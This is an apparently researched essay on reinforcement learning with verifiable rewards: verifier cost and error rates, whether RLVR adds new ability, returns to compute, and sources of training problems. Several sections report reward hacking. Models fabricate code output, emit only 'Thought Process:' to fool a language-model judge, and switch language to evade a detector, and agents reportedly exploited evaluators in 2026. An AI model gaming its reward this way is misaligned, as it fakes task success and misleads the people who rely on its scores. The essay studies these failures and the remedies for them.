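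A good test would have researchers rate many tasks for checkability in advance, then compare AI's progress on tasks with similar amounts of human data and similar spending. Expert judges would have to grade the work that no program can. If AI improved as fast on the hard-to-check tasks as on the easy-to-check ones, that would be strong evidence against the claims of both Wei and Karpathy. Without such controls, the faster progress in mathematics and code could partly reflect that companies spend more on them, or that progress is harder to notice in fields such as strategy.

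### What a correct answer costs

If a model succeeds on a fraction *s* of its attempts, it needs 1/*s* attempts on average for each success, and the developer pays to generate and check every one of them. So

cost per verified answer = (cost of generating + cost of checking) / *s*

Suppose an attempt costs 1 cent and the model succeeds 2% of the time. If an automatic check costs a hundredth of a cent, a verified answer costs $0.0101 / 0.02, or about $0.51, nearly all of it spent on generating about 50 attempts. If a person has to check each attempt for $20, a verified answer costs $20.01 / 0.02, or about $1,000.

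A person might charge $20 to check an answer and $200 to write a correct one. If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, getting one correct answer takes 50 checks on average and costs $1,000, five times as much as hiring the person to write it. Checking the model's attempts becomes cheaper only when more than about 10% of them succeed, which is the cost of checking divided by the cost of solving. Expensive checks are therefore least affordable on the hard problems from which the model has most to learn.

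A cheap, rough check can come before the human one. If an automatic screen passed every right answer and removed 95% of the wrong ones, the person would check only about three or four of the 50 attempts, and the cost per verified answer would fall from $1,000 to about $70. This works only if the screen keeps the one right answer.

### Errors matter most on hard problems

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that passes, and a false negative is a right answer that fails. If *t* is the share of right answers that pass and *f* is the share of wrong answers that pass, then

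share of passed answers that are right = *s·t* / (*s·t* + (1 − *s*)·*f*)

Take a verifier that passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones.

| Share of attempts that are right | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% |

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 100,000 attempts will produce about 100 right answers and 99,900 wrong ones. A verifier that passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones will pass 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so about ten out of eleven passed answers are wrong. On a problem that the model gets right half the time, about 99% of the answers that the same verifier passes are right. To reach 99% on the harder problem, the verifier could pass only about one in 100,000 wrong answers.

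How much this harms the loop depends on which wrong answers pass. In the ideal case from the discussion of ReST-EM, one round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by its chance of passing. If every wrong answer has the same 1% chance of passing each time, each round improves the odds in favour of right answers a hundredfold. A 0.1% share of right answers rises to 9% after one round, 91% after two and 99.9% after three, so the errors add a couple of rounds of training. If the verifier instead always passes the same 1% of wrong answers, the share still reaches 9% after the first round. But the remaining wrong answers then pass every time, as the right ones do, so the share stays at 9% however long training continues.

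### Which mistakes verifiers make

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier error in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on an automatic verifier's scores. It found that programs that compare an answer with a key rarely accept a wrong one. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are right, but they reject between 7% and 14% of right answers on average. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. In another audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers. That audit also found a checker that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

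Software tests more often make the opposite mistake of passing faulty programs, and language models that grade answers also tend to be too lenient. Because there are exceptions, Gupta and Joshi say the direction of the error depends on what the verifier checks and who built it. Answer keys contain errors too. Even Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem.

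A verifier's error rates can also change as the model improves. In one study in the survey, a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. So the 1% in the table above is probably optimistic for hard problems, where errors already matter most in the formula. The study did not measure the verifier during training, and Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis that verifiers with an answer key get worse in the same way.

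### Training with random errors

Several researchers have deliberately corrupted the scores during training to see what happens. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, began with a mathematical model of GRPO, a popular training method for RLVR. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The average score of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

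J = *t* − *f*

which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses. If *p* is the probability of a wrong answer, their model predicts that it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the spread of the scores within a group. Everything on the right apart from J is positive. So the model improves when J is above 0, drifts when J is 0 and gets worse when J is below 0, and random errors change only the speed.

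Rad and colleagues tested this on Python problems with a language model with three billion weights, and the results changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. But training runs have a limited budget, so slower learning produces a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in these tests solved 20.8% of problems on a single try after training with correct scores. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. The theory treats the two kinds of error alike, so the gap suggests that false positives do some extra damage.

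Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on 374 short Python problems. They grouped the attempts at each problem and, with a set probability, reversed all the test results in a group. With correct results, the model's average score on 90 other problems was 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. The score stayed within one percentage point of that when they reversed up to 20% of the groups and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. The range of uncertainty at 20% includes a loss of nearly three points, so the title overstates the evidence, as Plesner and colleagues more or less admit.

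The way the researchers added the errors probably explains some of this tolerance. Reversing a whole group of scores exactly reverses the training signal for that problem, so with 10% of the groups reversed, 80% of the signal remains on average. When they instead reversed the results of individual attempts at the same 10% rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups, but they ran the individual version only twice.

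Tolerance also varies between models. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed scores on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with correct scores. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so there is much less evidence about other models.

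### Errors that a model can exploit

Reward hacking becomes possible when the verifier's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They added one kind of error at a time to the scores and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. With correct scores, both models went from about 20% right to about 90%.

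False negatives mostly delayed learning, even in extreme cases. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at the sums.

False positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50, and the models stopped improving because every attempt earned the same score. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the final result was worse, even though fewer wrong answers passed at the start of training. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors pushed the models towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

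In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% when the verifier scored answers correctly. The effects differed because the model could start a normal solution with "Certainly" and still work out the sum, but to use "python" it wrote something that looked like code and then made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

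Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. They measured how common each phrase was before training, and whether answers containing it were right more or less often than average. Rewarding a common phrase that went with wrong answers made the model collapse, while phrases that went with right answers usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

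A model can exploit a verifier even when the verifier makes no mistakes about what it checks. Tests can prove that a program is faulty by finding an input on which it fails, but no set of tests can prove that a program is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a reward that gives *b*, without checking, whenever the model calls a program correct, and *r* when the model calls it faulty and provides an input that makes it fail. If the model finds such an input in a fraction *p* of its attempts on faulty programs, searching for one earns *p·r* on average, while calling the program correct always earns *b*. The model should keep searching as it trains when *pr/b* is greater than 1. One of their models started with *p* = 0.735, so with *r* = 1, it should earn more by searching only if *b* is less than 0.735.

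Experiments with small models tested the prediction in seven settings, including logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run with *pr/b* above 1 collapsed. Just below 1, a run could avoid collapse if the model got better at finding proof quickly enough, while runs with random rewards of the same average value always collapsed. Raising the reward for finding faults much further, to a ratio of 3, left the two code models recognising only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct.

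Gupta and Joshi also describe models exploiting verifiers that nobody had weakened on purpose. In one experiment, a language model acted as the judge, and 94% of the trained model's answers ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:". In 2026, AI agents also exploited automated evaluators in several incidents outside controlled studies.

### Remedies

The most common remedy is a more accurate verifier, but the gains in training are often small. *xVerify*, a trained verifier, is far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers, but using it to score answers during training improved the final model by only 0.8 percentage points. Another option, which takes less compute, is to keep the rule-based checker and send only the answers it rejects to a small language model. In one study in the survey, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made training 6% slower.

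*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses these appeals to estimate how often the verifier rejects right answers, so that training can correct for it. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the researchers had added errors of a known kind, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. In another study, where the errors in the answer key matched the model's own mistakes, the correction failed and only rechecking the key helped.

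Other remedies aim to keep models from exploiting the judge. Researchers can find tricks that fool a judge and train it to reject them, but when one group did this and then searched for new tricks, the improved judges still accepted wrong answers up to 31% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov found that their models did better when the reward for finding faults started high and fell later in training. On their harder logic puzzles, models trained this way still gave the right verdict on at least 67% of the unprovable goals. When the reward was low from the start, that share fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to 47% at most.

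Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven studies had tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

Egashira and colleagues used the correct verifier on only some of the training steps. Using it every tenth step was enough that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required it on every second step, and even then the model in most cases kept using the trick alongside its correct working. Their correct verifier was a program that cost almost nothing to run. Paying a person $20 an answer to check the 256 answers in every tenth step would have cost about $256,000 over the 500 steps, and checking every second step would have cost about $1.3 million.

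## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: new ability or better use of old ability?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) updates the model after each batch of attempts and learns from both right and wrong answers, whereas expert iteration trains in separate rounds and discards the wrong ones. RLVR is now a leading way to train language models on mathematics and code, and it has raised their scores a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve problems that were beyond it or only makes the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. This matters for the human-data ceiling, because a method that only makes a model more reliable at what it learned from human text will stop helping once the model is reliable.

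### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1

*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, gave the method its name. Developers were already using reinforcement learning to make chatbots helpful, scoring answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* kept this procedure but replaced the reward model with a program that can compare answers with a key or check whether the model followed an instruction such as "answer in three paragraphs". This stage came after the model had learned from human preferences. It raised scores on tests like GSM8K, while scores elsewhere held steady.

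DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied on the verifier much more heavily. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pre-training to RLVR without first being trained on worked solutions. DeepSeek thought that copying human reasoning would limit the model to the level of its examples. R1-Zero was rewarded for a correct final answer or for code that passed its tests, and for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate, marked places. It wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

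During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per question. It reached 86.7% when it answered each question several times and gave the most common answer. Nobody had shown it how to reason at length, but its answers grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens (word fragments). It also began to recheck its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

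The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did poorly at ordinary writing. So DeepSeek brought back human-style material for the released model, R1. It started with thousands of conversational examples, ran RLVR, fine-tuned the model on selected answers, and then ran reinforcement learning again with both verifiers and reward models. The second run lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

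### How the update works

RLVR tries to maximize the model's average score:

J(θ) = E_x E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a problem, y is an answer from the model π, and r is the verifier's score, usually 1 or 0. E means the average, first over the model's answers to each problem and then over the problems.

A score of 1 means little on a problem the model nearly always solves, so training compares each score with what the model usually earns on that problem. PPO estimates the usual score with a second network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which replaces the second network with the group's average score. Each answer then has an advantage:

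A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

GRPO saves a lot of memory. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually needs many more answers per problem than other methods, because it can judge an answer only against the others in its group.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Training then moves the weights in the direction

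Σ A_i · ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x)

where ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of answer *i* fastest. The two correct answers become more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. The upward and downward pushes balance, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
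|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success gets a strong push upwards, and a rare failure gets an equally strong push downwards. Because eight answers are a small sample, GRPO also limits how far one group can move the model. If ρ_i is the answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, the quantity to maximize is

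min( ρ_i·A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i ) − β·KL

With ε = 0.2, raising a correct answer's probability by more than 20% does not improve the objective any further. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

Expert iteration would have ignored the six wrong answers and kept sampling from the same model until the next round. *DeepSeekMath* isolates the effect of more frequent updating by comparing two methods that both train only on correct answers. One collected those answers from the starting model, and the other from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early in training, but later the second did clearly better. This makes sense because late in training the starting model's answers no longer resemble what the current model would write.

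If all eight answers fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problem then contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight tries in 85% of groups, and all 16 in 72% of groups of 16. At one success in 10,000, about 99.8% of groups of 16 produce no signal. Some developers drop problems with no correct answers from the batch, along with those the model always solves. So with RLVR, a model learns least from the problems it would need new skills to solve, which agrees with the weak exploration that Havrilla and colleagues found in earlier methods.

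### More tries against more training

If RLVR adds ability, a trained model should solve problems that the base model (the model before RLVR) cannot solve even with many tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the pass@k of models before and after RLVR.

In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. RLVR raises its success rate on one to 90% and lowers it on the other to 0.1%, so pass@1 rises from 5% to about 45%. With 128 tries per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model solves the second only 12% of the time, so pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to about 56%.

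Real models behaved somewhat like this. Yue and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school level to competitions. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them on every set when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 tries than its trained version. Two models from other groups with especially strong AIME results were nearly 30% ahead of their base models with one try, and the base models still overtook them with more tries. Results for programming and for problems with pictures followed the same pattern.

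Yue and colleagues also tracked a model during training and found that pass@1 on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Six popular algorithms gave similar results, and with each, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So RLVR was also far from making full use of what the base model could already do. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, raised the results at every number of tries.

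Many tries can also produce right answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check, the researchers manually reviewed the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which are too small to compare the models. Luck is a weaker explanation for the programming results, since a guess seldom passes a whole set of tests.

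These experiments are good evidence that RLVR, as researchers applied it to small open models up to early 2025, mostly made existing solutions more frequent. They are weaker evidence for the broader claim that a trained model's ability is bounded by its base model's. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so a correct solution is always "in" the base model in a sense. But a Go network that begins with random moves also gives every legal move some probability, and nobody would say that it already had AlphaGo Zero's skill. Yue and colleagues accept that a base model could find any solution in an astronomical number of tries, so they base their argument on the solutions it finds within 128 or 1,024. They leave open whether much longer training would eventually let a model solve problems that its base model can't solve in that many tries. Increasing the number of answers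 per problem from 8 to 32 helped only slightly.

### Longer training and problems the model never solved

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) dispute the idea that reinforcement learning only amplifies answers already latent in the base model. They claim that prolonged training uncovers strategies that base models cannot reach "even under extensive sampling".

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a companion report from NVIDIA, describes the training of a model of this kind. The company started with a small model of 1.5 billion weights that had already learned from R1's reasoning, and trained it for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Long runs tend to suffer from entropy collapse, in which the model settles on a narrow set of answers and has little variety left to learn from. NVIDIA raised the upper limit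 in the clipping formula so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster, and it dropped problems that the model always solved or always failed. When progress stalled or scores fell, it made the current model the new reference copy and continued training. One such reset recovered the coding score after a sharp fall.

Single-try (pass@1) scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The large gain on puzzles could mean that RLVR helps more where human text offers little practice. But these scores don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same puzzles in 256 tries.

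*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. After RLVR with correct scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the base model's best result from 16 tries, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. This is only modest evidence of a new ability in one model, because 16 tries is far fewer than the 128 or more at which Yue and colleagues saw base models pull ahead.

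Two methods from 2026 aim at the problems that produce no signal, and both start by giving the model some help.

Cai and colleagues had a model try each training problem 256 times. They picked ten problems it could barely solve and ten just beyond its ability, and had a stronger model write solutions to them. They fine-tuned the model on these 20 solutions, trained it with ordinary GRPO, and ran this whole cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests ended 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR ended 0.5 points below them. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed in all 256 tries.

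These numbers overstate the gain. The number of unsolved problems fell only from 538 to 350, so 38 problems that a base model had solved went unsolved after training. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 tries on average will fail all 256 tries 37% of the time. The starting scores are also strangely low. A model that DeepSeek had distilled from a version of R1 solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on one try and 16.7% within 256 tries, which is worse than random guessing. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer or to put it in the expected form. For one of the five models, Qwen3 8B, ordinary RLVR reached a higher pass@256 on two of the three tests. Even if the gains are real, part of the new ability came from a stronger model's solutions, so the experiment is better evidence of how little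 teaching RLVR needs than of what it can do alone.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) adds two worked examples to half of the prompts at the start of training, then steadily reduces that share to zero. One test used Q, an unusual programming language for financial databases that appears rarely in public code. The base model, which had some Q in its training data, solved 0.0% of the 136 test problems, or 0.4% with examples in the prompt. After training with GRPO alone, it wrote valid Q 89.1% of the time but solved only 5.0% of the problems. When the fading examples were added to GRPO training, it wrote valid Q 80.9% of the time and solved 26.3% of the problems.

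GRPO could get started on Q because the verifier gave partial credit for each test a program passed, so some answers could score higher than others even when none was a complete solution. The examples then gave the model more useful approaches to try. Examples can also lower accuracy. When Agashe and colleagues used another training algorithm on small puzzles, examples raised accuracy at sorting words from 20% to 67% but lowered it on matrix operations from 8.7% to 1.7%. The Q result is still fairly good evidence that RLVR can extend a skill the base model almost entirely lacked, although it comes from one model and measures success on a single try, not on hundreds.

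### Gains from random scores

Some gains from RLVR do not depend on correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on 500 problems from MATH rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the 21.4-point gain was already in the model. If the same thing happened in the run with correct rewards, it could account for nearly three-quarters of that gain.

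The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts no improvement here, since a verifier that scores at random has J = 0. The gains seldom appeared elsewhere. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's own gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model.

One proposed explanation is that the clipping step in GRPO favours habits the model already has, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code happens to help on MATH. Another is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the MATH problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On the fresh arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, only correct scores gave steady improvement, while random scores made training unstable and reversed scores made performance collapse.

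*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that leaked test problems do not fully explain the gains from random rewards. It notes that its own training problems do not appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but acknowledges that Qwen's developers reported a close similarity between MATH's training and test problems. It argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

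Another explanation is that strong models lose less from training on random rewards, because most of the answers that happen to be rewarded are right anyway. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested whether this could be the full explanation. It trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pre-training and one after some further training, on the same stored answers with the same random scores. The results differed, so the difference must come from the models. Training on prompts of random tokens with no hint of a task produced little improvement, which suggests that the prompts need to call up some skill the model already has.

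Nobody has settled which explanation is right, and the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Even so, a rise on an old benchmark after RLVR, especially in a Qwen model, is weak evidence that the model learned from the verifier, unless training with random scores fails to produce the same rise. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends treating claimed gains in reasoning as provisional until researchers run a small set of controls. It also lists side effects that benchmark scores can hide, such as models answering more often when they should decline, or their confidence matching their accuracy less well.

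Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied whether the gains carry over to new problems. They derived a guaranteed minimum for a trained model's average score on unseen problems of the same kind. The guarantee is stronger when the change in the model is easier to describe, for the same reason that a short rule that fits a lot of data is less likely to fit by accident. They trained a model with RLVR, then trained a second copy to imitate it while adjusting only a tiny number of values. This compressed copy kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

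So the gains in those runs were not memorized answers. But the tiny size of the change suggests that the base model already contained most of what it needed, because a handful of numbers can hold little new mathematics. They might hold a general habit, such as checking each step before going on, which could make many problems solvable at once. The training would then add little knowledge but still let the model solve new problems, so it could be described both as better use of old knowledge and as a new ability.

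n that case the same training run would count as better use of old knowledge and also as a new ability, depending on whether one looks at the knowledge or at the problems solved.

### What extra computing buys

RLVR can improve a model by teaching it to give better answers of the same length or to make good use of much longer ones. The developer pays for the first improvement mainly once, during training, while longer answers cost more every time somebody uses the model.

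In R1-Zero, the gains in accuracy are hard to separate from the increase in answer length, because the two rose together. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. *Scaling Up RL* separates them more clearly, since validation scores kept rising in the second of its eight training stages while answer length stayed about the same. In later stages, length and scores rose together again. Doubling the length limit near the end, from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, brought only marginal improvements.

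Long answers also affect how to interpret the pass@k results. A base model that tries a problem 256 times is searching, but it needs an outside verifier to pick out the successful try. A model that reasons at length can try several approaches within one answer, detect that some fail, and select one without a verifier. RLVR may therefore move part of the search inside the answer, which helps a user who has no verifier, even if the base model could have found the same solution through repeated sampling.

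In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated how fast the gains grow with computing power. He started from two charts OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots accuracy on AIME against the computing used for reinforcement learning, the other against the computing used to think about each problem. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but each seems to span a factor of about 100. Over that range, longer thinking raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much of it. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate: accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3.

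Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it think for three times as long. He also found that most of the improvement from the original base model to o1 came from using about 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning gave a notable but smaller improvement when the number of tokens was fixed.

Poor returns did not matter much at first, because reinforcement learning was a small part of the total training cost. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the AI company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord estimates that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, and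 concludes that such cheap gains were nearly over.

Ord's figure of a million is much less certain than the charts. It combines the two-to-one relationship from AIME with other researchers' rough estimates of how much extra thinking is worth a hundredfold increase in pre-training, so an error in either would change it enormously. The AIME curves also show the effect of doing more of roughly the same training, but methods change. In small experiments, NVIDIA's changes to GRPO raised AIME scores by up to 5% without a large increase in computing power. Ord's estimate is therefore better evidence about returns to computing power with the methods of 2024 and 2025 than about how far reinforcement learning can go.

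Some replies to Ord dispute the conclusion he draws from the numbers. One is that all spending on computing will slow when companies can no longer finance its growth, so the limit applies to every stage of training. Others doubt that pre-training had stalled, which his conclusion also assumes. They point out that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. Ord answers that a single benchmark is a poor guide, since each one goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a few years.

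The most relevant reply is that RLVR can matter without raising general ability. It can teach particular skills well, and one of those skills might be preparing the problems and verifiers a model needs to learn the next skill. Progress through RLVR would then depend less on how much computing power a developer can add to a fixed set of problems, and more on a steady supply of new problems of the right difficulty.

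## Where the problems come from

A verifier can score any attempt, but a model learns from the scores only when some attempts at a problem pass and others fail. Training therefore uses up problems. A problem may be too hard to learn from at first, then useful until the model can solve it reliably.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about how difficult training tasks should be. Several wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One would also include some tasks that the model never passes, because practice on other tasks may help it learn to solve them. The same person would drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

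RLVR removes the need for people to write solutions, but it has relied heavily on problems that people wrote or selected. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) argues that such problems may have little to teach a system that surpasses human intelligence. A Dagens PS article about expert trainers, *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, describes an early hint of this. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT answers them in half an hour.

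When a verifier needs no answer key, people can pose problems they cannot solve themselves, so human-written problems limit a model less strictly than human-written solutions do. Mathematics has plenty of open conjectures, but a conjecture helps training only if the model sometimes proves it, and few people have any reason to write the thousands of intermediate problems that might lead up to it. If human-written problems also come to limit models, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of problems slightly beyond the model's current ability than a shortage of very hard ones.

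### Why a game supplies its own problems

Self-play keeps games at the right difficulty because a network plays against a copy of itself. As the network improves, its opponent stops making the mistakes that decided earlier games, so the positions get harder. Mathematics problems, however, do not get harder as the solver improves.

A developer can try to create an opponent by having one model, the proposer, write problems for another, the solver. If the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it could win by writing impossible or meaningless problems. A Go player can't do this, because every position comes from legal moves and the rules decide who won. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2026) points out that a player can't keep challenging an improving opponent without improving too. A proposer, however, can find a type of question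 that the solver gets wrong without understanding why it is hard.

### Varying known problems

The easiest way to get a new problem is to change an old one. A program can put new numbers into a template and calculate the answer, producing unlimited problems of adjustable difficulty. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) notes that collections made this way rely on a small number of hand-designed task types, 35 in one case and up to 100 in another, so the problems repeat the same few patterns of reasoning. A language model can rewrite problems more freely, but if it also works out the answers, its mistakes end up in the answer key.

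Another method is to break something that works and use the repair as a training task. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLI-Gym, in which AI agents damage a computer system to create such tasks. Companies that sell training data do something similar with real software. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, they buy code repositories that record both the bugs and the engineers' fixes, and an AI developer gives its model the version from before the fix. Either way, a working version already exists, which makes the repair much easier to check.

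### Puzzles that come with a checker

ReSyn (He et al.) automates the design of new types of puzzle. It starts with about 100 keywords, such as "stable matching" and "graph coloring", and has Claude 3.5 Sonnet write eight small programs for each. Each program generates puzzles at a chosen level of difficulty, puts them into words, and checks the answers. In one example, the solver has to find the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers, and the grid grows with the difficulty level.

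Claude then reviewed the code and wording, and revised the programs that failed the review. It also tried the puzzles. He and colleagues kept a program only if Claude's success rate fell significantly as the difficulty level rose, which removed programs whose puzzles were always trivial or always impossible. The 418 programs they kept, out of roughly 800, produced about 16,000 training problems.

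After RLVR on these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, which covers 23 types of reasoning task. On GSM8K it rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, although ReSyn contains no school word problems as such. On a much harder version of Big-Bench Hard it rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving the most common answer to each type of task would have scored 13.1%.

The Big-Bench Hard result probably overstates how well the skill transfers, because He and colleagues derived many of the keywords by showing a model one problem from each of the benchmark's tasks. The gains in mathematics are better evidence of transfer.

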